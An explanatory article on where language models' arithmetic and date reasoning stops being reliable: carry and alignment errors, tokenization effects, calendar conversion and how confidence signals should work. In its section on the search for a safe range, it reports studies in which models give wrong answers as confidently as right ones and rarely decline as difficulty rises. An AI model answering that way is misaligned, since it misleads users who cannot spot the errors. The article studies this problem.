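# When a language model is reliable on only part of a task's range, and how it should signal the limit

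## What does it mean for a model's competence to end inside a task?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and people use them for sums, dates and unit conversions as well as prose. Their reliability on these tasks is often uneven. A model can add short numbers almost without fault, fail on most long ones, and present both results in the same assured tone. Researchers study where such limits lie and what a model should do when a request falls beyond one.

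Suppose a hypothetical model adds whole numbers. In 80% of the requests it receives, the numbers are short enough that it gets 99% of the sums right. In the other 20%, the numbers are longer and it gets only 10% right. It words its answers the same way in both cases. Out of 1,000 requests, it answers 812 correctly (792 short sums and 20 long ones) and 188 wrongly, and 180 of the wrong answers are long sums. Its overall accuracy is about 81%, which is far from its accuracy on either short or long sums. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes errors of this sort as local and opaque, meaning that they occur in particular places and the user has trouble seeing where.

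The range of a task is the set of inputs it covers, ordered by a measurable property, such as number of digits. The accuracy profile is the model's rate of correct answers at each part of that range. For the invented model, it stays at 99% and then drops to 10%. The competence boundary is the part of the range where the profile falls below the accuracy that a given use requires. A silent error is a wrong answer with no sign that it is less reliable than a right one. All 188 of the invented model's errors are silent, including the eight on short sums.

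Where a model's competence ends depends on the accuracy that a use requires. Someone checking a rough estimate may be content with 90%, and by that standard the invented model is competent on every short sum. A payroll office that needs 99.9% will find no competent region. Published definitions set the level differently. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which a given model's accuracy on a task reaches a set threshold, and it marks off the regions above 90% and below 10%. *RBF++* (2025), which extends the framework, keeps those cut-offs. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) follows psychological testing and puts a model's ability at the point where it succeeds half the time, which is sensible for placing a model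 on a scale but too low for anyone who needs the sum to be right.

A boundary can also be gradual. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on multiplication, it was right more than 90% of the time for products up to about 220,000 and less than 10% of the time for products above 2 million. Across the nearly tenfold range in between, the model was neither reliable nor almost always wrong. Accuracy can also fall and then recover across a task's range, which gives one task several boundaries.

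A profile is worth reporting partly because an average, though much easier to report, changes with the mix of questions. If long sums rose from 20% to 50% of the invented model's requests, its accuracy would fall from 81% to about 55% with no change in the model. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives a real example. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct averaged 62% on a set of questions dominated by natural-science knowledge. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40% without changing the curve of accuracy against difficulty.

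### A boundary belongs to a model in a mode

The number of digits at which a language model stops adding reliably depends on the model and on whether it answers at once, after written reasoning, or with tools. The limit is not a property of addition alone, since a pocket calculator can add the same numbers correctly.

Chen and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, in three modes on their set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers and long chains of steps. It scored 57% when it reasoned in writing, about 72% when it could call a tool for the calculations, and about 78% when it wrote its plan as a program. They explain the gain by splitting the work into planning and calculating. A tool nearly removes the limit on calculation but leaves the limit on planning. On this account, tools move the boundary of the model's competence and change what causes it, so a model with a calculator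 can still fail on a problem that takes too many steps to lay out.

The same holds for newer systems. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had a group of mostly frontier models add increasingly long numbers. Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Without code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped like that of the other models. AAclaim such as "Gemini cannot add long numbers" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version and whether code execution was enabled.

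### A clear question and a working method

Much of the research on what models do not know concerns a different failure, the missing fact. If a model did not learn a small town's 1931 population in training, working more carefully will not supply it. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work on "knowledge boundaries" as mainly about factual recall, sensitivity to phrasing, and abstention. Methods for teaching models to decline questions also developed around missing facts. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one example, R-Tuning, which trains a model not to answer questions beyond its stored knowledge.

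Definitions from that field do not always apply here. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, draw the boundary between questions a model can confidently answer and questions it cannot. That criterion is risky for long addition, because the model may appear just as confident when it makes a silent error as when it answers correctly. A boundary based on accuracy avoids this problem, but finding it requires knowing the correct answers.

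Unanswerable questions are a separate case because every model should decline them, however capable it is. One example is a puzzle about when a train arrives that leaves out when it departed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that four models did this well when information was missing, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95, and less well when the question rested on fabricated evidence or an impossible premise. Good scores on unanswerable questions are weak evidence of how a model will handle a sixty-digit sum, which has one right answer and which a model should decline or attempt depending on its ability.

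An ambiguous question calls for a different response from one that is beyond the model's competence. "Thirty days after 03/04/2026" could count from March 4 or April 3, so it makes sense to ask which date is meant. Asking wouldn't help with a long addition, because the question is already clear.

In the remaining case, the question is clear and the model has a method that works on easier inputs, but it makes a mistake in applying it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers evidence from inside a model that was adding three numbers at a time. When the model gave a wrong total, its internal state usually still held the right sum for each column, and the error was in the carry. A minority of the errors did come from the column sums, so the claim that the model had a working method fits most of the failures there, but not all. Bie and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that current models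 rely on error-prone strategies and have not found a reliable implementation of addition. The two views are compatible if "method" means a procedure good enough for short inputs, which is all that a boundary inside a task requires.

A model's competence can also end partway through a task even when no step has become harder, because small errors add up. Suppose a process gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will finish ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it will finish a hundred steps without error about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

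### What a signal has to do

A signal is anything in the output that a user or another program can use to judge how much to rely on the answer. The simplest is a stated confidence, which can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Among all the answers to which a model attaches confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be right:

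P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

The invented model could meet this condition by attaching "81%" to every answer. It would be almost perfectly calibrated across all requests, but its users would be no better off.

That constant figure lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A confidence of 81% on everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing. If the invented model gave 99% confidence on short sums and 10% on long ones, it would stay calibrated and its AUROC would rise to about 0.97. It wouldn't reach the maximum of 1 because the model gets a few short sums wrong and a few long ones right.

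Abstention means declining to answer. If the invented model abstained on every long sum, its wrong answers per thousand requests would fall from 188 to 8. It would also withhold 20 answers that would have been right, each of which counts as a false alarm.

In a handoff, the model passes the computation to a calculator, a program, a stronger model or a person. The user still gets an answer if the model makes the handoff and reports the result faithfully. Bie and colleagues saw Gemini fail at both. Which of these actions suits a given request depends on what is available and how serious an error would be.

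A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. A probe might detect a coming error that isn't evident in the text. But being able to read a quantity from the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies networks that perform well overall but fail on particular inputs. It reports that probes could read intermediate sums in these networks, but it does not claim that an internal layer computes them.

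### The search for a safe range

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for regions where users could fully trust a model. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT line, ten from Meta's LLaMA and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by scientists. The five tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming text or data in practical ways. The team gave the models each item in 15 natural phrasings, classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and ranked the items by how hard people expect them to be. For addition, the number of carries best predicted how hard people expected an item to be.

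Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, as one would hope, but no model family had an error-free range, even among easy items. The one near-exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has seen a model add fifty-digit numbers and then watches it fail at "Add 3913 and 92", although it may answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly. These profiles are less regular than that of the invented model, which stays level at 99% for part of the range.

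Avoidance fell sharply from the early GPT-3 models onward and had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Much of the early avoidance was text that failed to address the question, so losing it was not necessarily a loss of safety. When later models did avoid a question, they more often gave a lack of knowledge as the reason, though not consistently. More damagingly, avoidance barely rose with difficulty, so it gave users little warning of where accuracy was falling. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause was training on human feedback, which had usually penalised answers that hedge.

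A separate experiment tested whether users could catch the errors themselves. People judged the models' outputs and could answer "unsure". They let few enough wrong answers through to make a safe region only for easy additions and a wider band of anagrams. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, volunteers typically took wrong answers for right ones 10 to 40% of the time. Most were not experts, so the result may not apply to, say, an accountant checking totals. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which 359 participants could consult ChatGPT on reasoning and knowledge questions. Those who consulted it followed its advice 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

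In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that the mismatch between what people and models find hard might diminish, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The 2024 study could not determine whether this had happened in later systems, because it left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues added a document of examples from newer models. In one, OpenAI's o1-preview solved an anagram of "electroluminescence" but then unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy" instead of "yummy". These hand-picked examples show that such failures persisted, but not how often they happen.

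The 2026 study by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues is more systematic. Across 15 models, those built for extended reasoning were clearly better at quantitative and logical work. Failure had also become easier to predict. A separate predictor, given only ratings of what each question demanded, distinguished a model's successes from its failures with an average AUROC of about 0.84, and about 0.75 on benchmarks it was not trained on. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5.

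Models have also begun to decline questions again, at least on matters of fact. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. In about April 2026 the lowest rate was 17%, from xAI's Grok 4.20. The models of 2020 to 2023 had been getting worse on a similar measure. The test covers missing facts, though, and a model that readily declines an obscure question may still answer a sixty-digit sum without hesitation.

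## Where does arithmetic break down, and why do the errors look like right answers?

Addition is convenient for finding where a model stops being reliable, because a program can generate sums of any length and check every answer. In February 2026 Bie and colleagues at Google generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Other wordings did not produce clearly better results. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code execution, and the open model Gemma 3 27B. All date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 can add much longer numbers.

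The grading ignored commas and accepted a response if any string of digits in it matched the sum, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would count as correct if the sum was 1234. Even with this generous grading, most of the models that worked without code made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but all fell well short of a simple calculator, especially beyond 50 digits.

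Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the sum. It still made errors when it didn't use the tool or when it miscopied a correct total from the script.

### Shifted columns and borderline carries

In long addition, a person lines up two numbers by place value, adds the columns from right to left, and carries 1 to the next column whenever a column comes to 10 or more. Most of the wrong answers Bie and colleagues collected look like mistakes in lining up or carrying.

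In a misalignment error, the answer looks like the sum of two numbers whose digits are out of line. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, it becomes 5,555,550 and the total becomes 5,679,006. The team counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test only about 0.002% of the time.

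A close-carry error happens just to the left of a column whose sum barely reaches 10 or barely misses it. In 5,143 + 2,651, the tens column is 4 + 5 = 9, so nothing carries and the total is 7,794. A model that carries anyway writes 7,894. In 5,143 + 2,661, the tens column is 4 + 6 = 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 7,704 instead of 7,804.

Misaligned numbers and borderline carries together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. The errors are far from random digits, but a matching pattern doesn't prove that a model was following the school method, and more than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither pattern.

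Borderline carries and misalignments also differ in how many digits they get wrong. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' wrong answers fell into two groups, one with very few wrong digits and one with many. Borderline carries made up much of the first group, and misalignments made up much of the second. A sixty-digit answer with one bad carry can have the right length and 59 correct digits, so the error is very hard to notice.

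Borderline carries also help explain why accuracy fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed length. Suppose a model handles every other column perfectly but gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A sum with *n* borderline carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 20-digit sum has about four of them, a 50-digit sum ten and a 100-digit sum twenty. If *p*, the chance of an error in each borderline column, is 2%, accuracy at those lengths would be about 92%, 82% and 67%. Someone who needs 90% accuracy could give this hypothetical model sums of up to about 26 digits, but someone who needs 99% could only give it sums of up to two or three digits.

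Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They chose *p* to match each model's error rate on these sums, then counted how many borderline carries the model got right before its first mistake. The formula often predicted these counts closely, and was closest for Gemma 3 27B. It was less accurate for the last borderline carry, which several models got right more often than predicted. Where the formula holds, a long run of correct digits gives no assurance that the next carry will be right.

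### Why a longer sum can be easier

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a multiple of three digits than at the lengths in between, so accuracy does not fall steadily with length. The effect was clearest for long numbers. The likely cause is tokenization, which splits text into the units (tokens) that a model processes. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 123456 into 123 and 456, but 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 made more mistakes when a short group was left at the end.

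GPT-4o groups digits into tokens of up to three digits, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to do the same. Their misalignment errors rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. When they misaligned numbers, they most often shifted them by three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which seem to process each digit separately, showed no such cycle and usually shifted numbers by one place. However, they tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

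Length is therefore an imperfect guide to where a model is reliable. A model like GPT-5 could be reliable enough for some purpose at 60 digits, but not at 61, and then be reliable enough again at 63. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would see only its best results.

The number of carries in a sum does not fully predict whether a model will get it wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) reports accuracy of 97.7 to 99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower accuracy on four and six digits. Among problems of the same length, however, a longer chain of carries did not always mean lower accuracy. One possible reason is that carrying is not hard in itself, and the difficulty may lie in columns that add to a number close to 10, the threshold for a carry. A column that adds to 17 also produces a carry, but it is well above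 that threshold.

### Rounding a noisy carry

*The Shape of Addition* offers an explanation of why borderline carries are a weak point. Its main experiments tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, with no written working. A language model writes a number from the left, so it must choose each digit using an estimate of the carry from columns it has not yet written.

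The central quantity is the carry potential, which measures how much is waiting in those columns:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down to a whole number gives the true carry.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential at the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add to 5, the carry raises that to 6, and the total is 651.

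On this account, the model has only a slightly noisy estimate of the carry potential Φ, and it rounds that estimate down. When Φ is 1.51, a little noise is harmless. If the last number is 183 instead of 136, Φ becomes 1.98. A small upward error then pushes the estimate past 2, and the model writes 798 instead of 698, with only the hundreds digit off by one.

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of such an error is

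P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds *z*. The best fit to Qwen3-4B's errors was a σ of about 0.05. With that much noise, the chance of an error is negligible at 1.51 and about 34% at 1.98.

The measured error rates did rise near whole numbers and fall between them, and the formula accounted for about 80% of their variation. The noise was 0.05 when adding three numbers, 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the error rate is nearly 5% even when the carry potential is halfway between two whole numbers. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed the same general pattern.

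This account fits well with the results from Google. In a sum of two numbers, a column that totals 9 puts the next column's carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that totals 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1. Bie and colleagues found that errors cluster on exactly these borderline carries in much larger models, though they did not examine the models' internals.

Another experiment tested whether Qwen3-4B uses the carry signal or merely contains it. The researchers pushed the model's final activations towards a higher or lower carry, and its most likely output digit changed accordingly. In the cases they show, states near a boundary needed a smaller push than states far from one. This intervention gives better evidence that the model uses the signal than a probe alone can, though the researchers show only a handful of cases in detail.

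The same team used the account to catch errors as the model wrote. At each digit, one probe estimates the column sum from the model's activations and another estimates the carry potential. If the digit does not equal the last digit of the column sum plus a plausible carry, the method replaces it. A tolerance of 0.1 keeps the method from replacing digits in close cases, so an estimated potential of 1.95 allows a carry of either 1 or 2.

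With that tolerance, the method fixed about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. Accuracy per digit rose from 86.3% to 89.6%. Without any tolerance, it fixed 44% of the wrong digits but made more of the right ones wrong, and accuracy reached only 87.3%. Prompting the model to redo a suspect digit lowered accuracy to 79.9%.

The improvement is smaller for someone who needs the whole number to be right. The share of sums with every digit correct rose from 28.1% to 32.4%, so about two-thirds were still wrong. The remaining errors came largely from the carry. Replacing the probe's estimate of the carry with the true value raised accuracy per digit to 96%, while supplying the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5%.

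### Multiplication goes wrong differently

Long multiplication involves carries, so noisy rounding might have explained its errors too. In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this idea on five small open models that answered without writing out their working. The 16,991 problems ranged from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits.

The noisy-rounding account did not hold for multiplication. On two-digit products, Qwen3.5-2B's errors did not cluster near whole-number carry potentials, and the noisy-rounding formula predicted the error rates worse than their average would (R² = −1.74). One likely reason is that the carries are much larger and more varied. The carry potential stays below 3 when a model adds three numbers, but it can reach 17 when it multiplies two two-digit numbers. Multiplication also adds up several partial products, which makes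 it harder to trace an error to one carry.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the digit it wrote was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model seems to track whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the digit itself. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The pattern therefore doesn't hold for every model, though the last two were so inaccurate that it might not have shown.

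Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right, and its wrong answers missed the true value by only 1.1% on average. For example, an answer of 3,236 to 67 × 48 would be 0.6% above the true product, 3,216. A rough check, such as multiplying 70 by 50, wouldn't reveal the error.

Bolton and colleagues connect these near misses to earlier evidence that some components of a language model estimate the size of an answer while others work out exact digits, so the size can be right when the digits are wrong. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models can find the first digit of an answer but fail to find the last, even though the last is easier. Models also struggle with the middle digits. A wrong answer is easy to accept when its opening digits are right and its length is about right.

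Much larger models also make this kind of error. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every answer right. In January 2026, GPT-5.2, told to answer with only the integer, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126. But it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. The wrong answer passes two common checks because it is close to the estimate 130 × 80 = 10,400 and its last digit is correct (7 × 2 = 14).

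Sato's tests of the older Qwen2.5 family suggest that as models improve, they make fewer errors, but their first errors become more plausible and harder to spot. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered 2 to 1 × 1. The 1.5-billion model answered 42 to 1 × 21. The 32-billion model was right on everything up to 33 × 33, then answered 1,006 to 34 × 29, where the correct answer is 986. A person could easily make that mistake by mishandling a carry.

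Casting out nines, an old hand check for sums, would catch some of these errors. It compares remainders after division by 9, which can be found by adding up the digits. Changing one digit by 1 always changes the remainder, so the check catches the error in 10,314 and any error from a single borderline carry. It misses a sum whose only error is misalignment, because shifting a number one place multiplies it by 10 and leaves its remainder the same.

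### How far multiplication goes in each mode

A zero-error horizon is the strictest boundary possible, since a single mistake sets it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, yet its horizon was 42. The horizon also varies with wording, and five versions of the same request gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct horizons from 26 to 43. GPT-5.2's horizon of 126 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will multiply smaller numbers correctly under another prompt or in a longer conversation.

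*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) looks instead at how accuracy falls as problems get harder. It measures difficulty by arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that are not zero. The load is 16 for both 47 × 36 (four digits, all nonzero) and 4,000 × 3,000 (eight digits, two nonzero). For two numbers without zeros, it is 64 if they have four digits each and 100 if they have five.

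Accuracy can drop steeply as the numbers get longer. The curve fitted for GPT-5.4 in April 2026 implies about 99.5% accuracy on three-digit by three-digit products without zeros, 68% on four by four, and less than 1% on five by five. Accuracy fell to the halfway point at a load of about 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. Load left much of the variation in individual results unexplained, so two problems with the same load need not be equally hard.

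How the numbers were presented also mattered. When Grok 4.20 received them as pictures of written-out words, its halfway point fell from a load of 70 to 51. Misreading was probably not the main cause, because the models read the numbers with more than 99% accuracy in separate tests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at loads of up to 100. In a longer test, it began making errors only at a load of about 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers. However, each test run took more than an hour, compared with minutes for the other models, and produced at least ten times as much output as theirs. Its advantage may come partly from working longer, and this comparison cannot separate that from better arithmetic at each step.

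Results for step-by-step working also depend on what counts as correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, April 2026), a study of seven older models, reports that GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved every product of two eight-digit numbers. Every model failed at fifteen digits, and some of the weaker ones failed at four. But the grading accepted any answer within 0.5% of the true value. The product of two eight-digit numbers has 15 or 16 digits, so an answer could pass with only the first few correct. The study therefore shows how large the numbers could get before the models failed to estimate the product, and the models may have stopped getting exact answers at much smaller sizes.

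How reliable a model appears also depends on how many attempts it gets. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 tries at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every ordinary addition problem at least once. In base 7, where a column carries at 7 instead of 10, the smallest DeepSeek model got 8% of three-digit sums right on its first try but solved 98% of them at least once. A user who sees only one attempt at such a sum will usually get a wrong answer, even though the model can produce the right one.

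Base-7 multiplication was harder still, with an average of 40% of problems unsolved after 32 tries. The procedure is the same as for decimal numbers except that digits carry at 7 instead of 10, so learning the steps is evidently not enough. Success on decimal problems probably depends partly on familiarity with decimal numbers.

These studies differ in their models as well as their modes. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (November 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it varies the method within the same models, three sizes of Qwen3. When the models wrote the calculation in Lean, a programming language mathematicians use for proofs, so that software could work out the result, average accuracy was higher and fell less as the numbers grew longer. As the number of operations increased, accuracy fell less for only two of the three sizes. This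 fits the split between planning and calculating that Chen and colleagues described.

Giving a model a calculator may not remove its errors on easy problems. Sato points out that the model may work out a small product itself instead of calling the tool, and get it wrong.

### The limits in late 2026

By November 2026 the strongest models could handle numbers well beyond these lengths. *Sketchpad* (2026) presents a small model built for exact arithmetic and compares it with four general models running at high reasoning effort, giving each model 20 problems per length. All four general models solved every sum of 10-digit and 30-digit numbers and every product of numbers with up to ten digits. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 on the longer problems.

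| Model, at high reasoning | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 15-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 |

In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro was starting to fail on products of ten-digit numbers. Seven months later, three models solved all 20 products of twenty-digit numbers. Progress in addition looks just as large when compared with Google's February results, but part of that difference arises because Bie and colleagues asked for just the answer, while the models in the November comparison used high reasoning. Even with high reasoning, the open model gpt-oss-120b failed on half of the 100-digit sums.

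A very small error rate per step is enough to cause the remaining failures. Gemini 4 Argon got 9 of the 20 thousand-digit sums right. If its errors were independent and equally likely in every column, it made about one error in every 1,250 columns. The same rate would produce a wrong answer in fewer than one in a hundred ten-digit sums. Everyday sums are far shorter than those these models got wrong at high reasoning.

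The specialised *Sketchpad* model has about 0.8 billion parameters and solved all 220 problems in the comparison, so exact arithmetic evidently doesn't require a large model. But each length had only 20 problems, and a model that gets one problem in ten wrong would still score 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores of 18 at 300 digits and 19 at 1,000 could easily differ by chance. A tester would need about 3,000 problems without an error to show with reasonable confidence that a model is 99.9% accurate at a given length.

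## Where does date reasoning break down?

Adding 10 days to a date depends on the length of the month, and sometimes on the year, whereas adding 10 to a whole number works the same way for every number. A model can do every sum correctly and still give the wrong date because it used a wrong fact about the calendar.

The Gregorian calendar, the one in general civil use, has months of 28 to 31 days. A year has a 29 February if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 2100 will not be. *DateSAT* (2026), which describes software for solving date problems, explains that this pattern repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days.

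Suppose someone asks for the date 10 days after 25 February 2100. The table compares the full rule with the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year.

| Step | Full rule | Four-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is 2100 a leap year? | No, because 400 does not divide it | Yes, because 4 divides it (**this step fails**) |
| Days left in February | 28 − 25 = 3 | 29 − 25 = 4 |
| Days to count into March | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
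| Answer | 7 March 2100 | 6 March 2100 |

Only the first step is wrong. Both subtractions in the last column are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The four-year rule works for every date from 1 March 1900 to 28 February 2100, so a model could learn it from modern text that contains few exceptions.

A model may also state the right fact and then fail to use it. *PAL* (2022) describes a model that was asked for the date 24 hours after the sixteenth birthday of someone born on the last day of February 2001. The model wrote that February's last day was the 28th, then answered 29 February 2017, which does not exist. When the model wrote a short program instead, the software's calendar handled the month end correctly.

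Finding the weekday of a distant date takes another kind of arithmetic. One can count the days from a date whose weekday is known, divide by 7 and keep the remainder. According to *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation to Determine the Gregorian Day* (2025), the leap-year exceptions are the awkward part of that count. Missing one leap day makes the answer wrong by one weekday.

Small models make mistakes even when the count is at most seven days. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), three models tried to complete all 49 sentences of the form "Two days from Monday is". Llama got 86% right, Qwen 77% and Mistral 59%. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) presents evidence that Llama-3.1-8B solves such problems with ordinary addition, although weekdays have no standard numbering. In that model, a total of 5 corresponded to Monday.

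### Other calendars and distant years

Many people use a second calendar alongside the Gregorian one, often for religious or traditional dates. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka, an Indian calendar. A typical question gave today's date in one calendar and asked for the date a few days or weeks later in another. Other questions asked for the date of a festival up to five years away. *SPAN* set "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060 and used 1,780 questions for each of these 21 dates.

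Six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B) averaged 34.5%, and none scored above 80% at any reference date. Their answers were usually 150 to 300 tokens long, so they included some working.

Accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. Questions starting from 2060 required counting no further ahead than those starting from 1960, so a longer count cannot explain the drop. A more likely reason is that the models' training text contains fewer examples of matching dates from the 2050s. Four of the six models also did better on festivals than on ordinary dates, which fits the idea that they were partly recalling dates they had seen.

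Every model was also 4 to 17 points more accurate when converting from a Gregorian date than when converting to one. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because conversions in online text usually start from Gregorian dates.

The average of 34.5% probably overstates how well the models could produce a date. Some questions gave a date and asked whether it was right. The correct answer was always "Yes", so a model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% on them. Accuracy on these questions was 3 to 37 percentage points higher than on questions that required a date.

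GPT-4o did far better when it could write code and call a calendar converter, averaging 95.31%. Giving it web search improved its accuracy by less than one point, and OpenAI's o1, a model built for extended reasoning, reached 59.29% without the converter. The team used the same converter to produce the answer key, so the 95.31% shows that GPT-4o could usually turn a question into the right program, but not that the converter was correct.

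All of these models date from early 2025 or before. Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, tested much newer models on a different system, the Chinese repeating cycle of sixty day names. If 1 October 1949 is the first day of a cycle, so is 30 November 1949, sixty days later. A model can name any other day by counting the days from a known date, dividing by 60, and using the remainder to find the day's place in the cycle.

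The table shows the share of 100 dates that each model named correctly. For the last column, the models also had a reference table that included the rule for counting days.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With reasoning and reference table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 86% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not tested | 71% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not tested | 96% | 99% |
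| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 98% | 98% |

The three Claude models ran at their low effort setting, so the strongest of them can do this calculation without much reasoning. The results don't show how they would do on the Hebrew or Islamic calendars, which have different rules.

The weaker models had two separate problems. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters almost never recalled a date with its correct day of the week to count from. Even with the reference table, Qwen3-32B reached only 29%, so it also had trouble using the rule or finishing the count within the length limit. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always found a correct starting point and usually counted correctly from it.

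Han and Liu also asked models for the weekdays of the same 100 dates. Answering directly, models with at least 4 billion parameters got 34 to 84% right, compared with 0 to 4% for the sixty-day cycle. Most of their wrong answers were off by one day. Their answers were very short, which suggests that they were recalling weekdays they had seen in text. So a model that names a weekday correctly may not have a method that works for another cycle.

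### When an era ends

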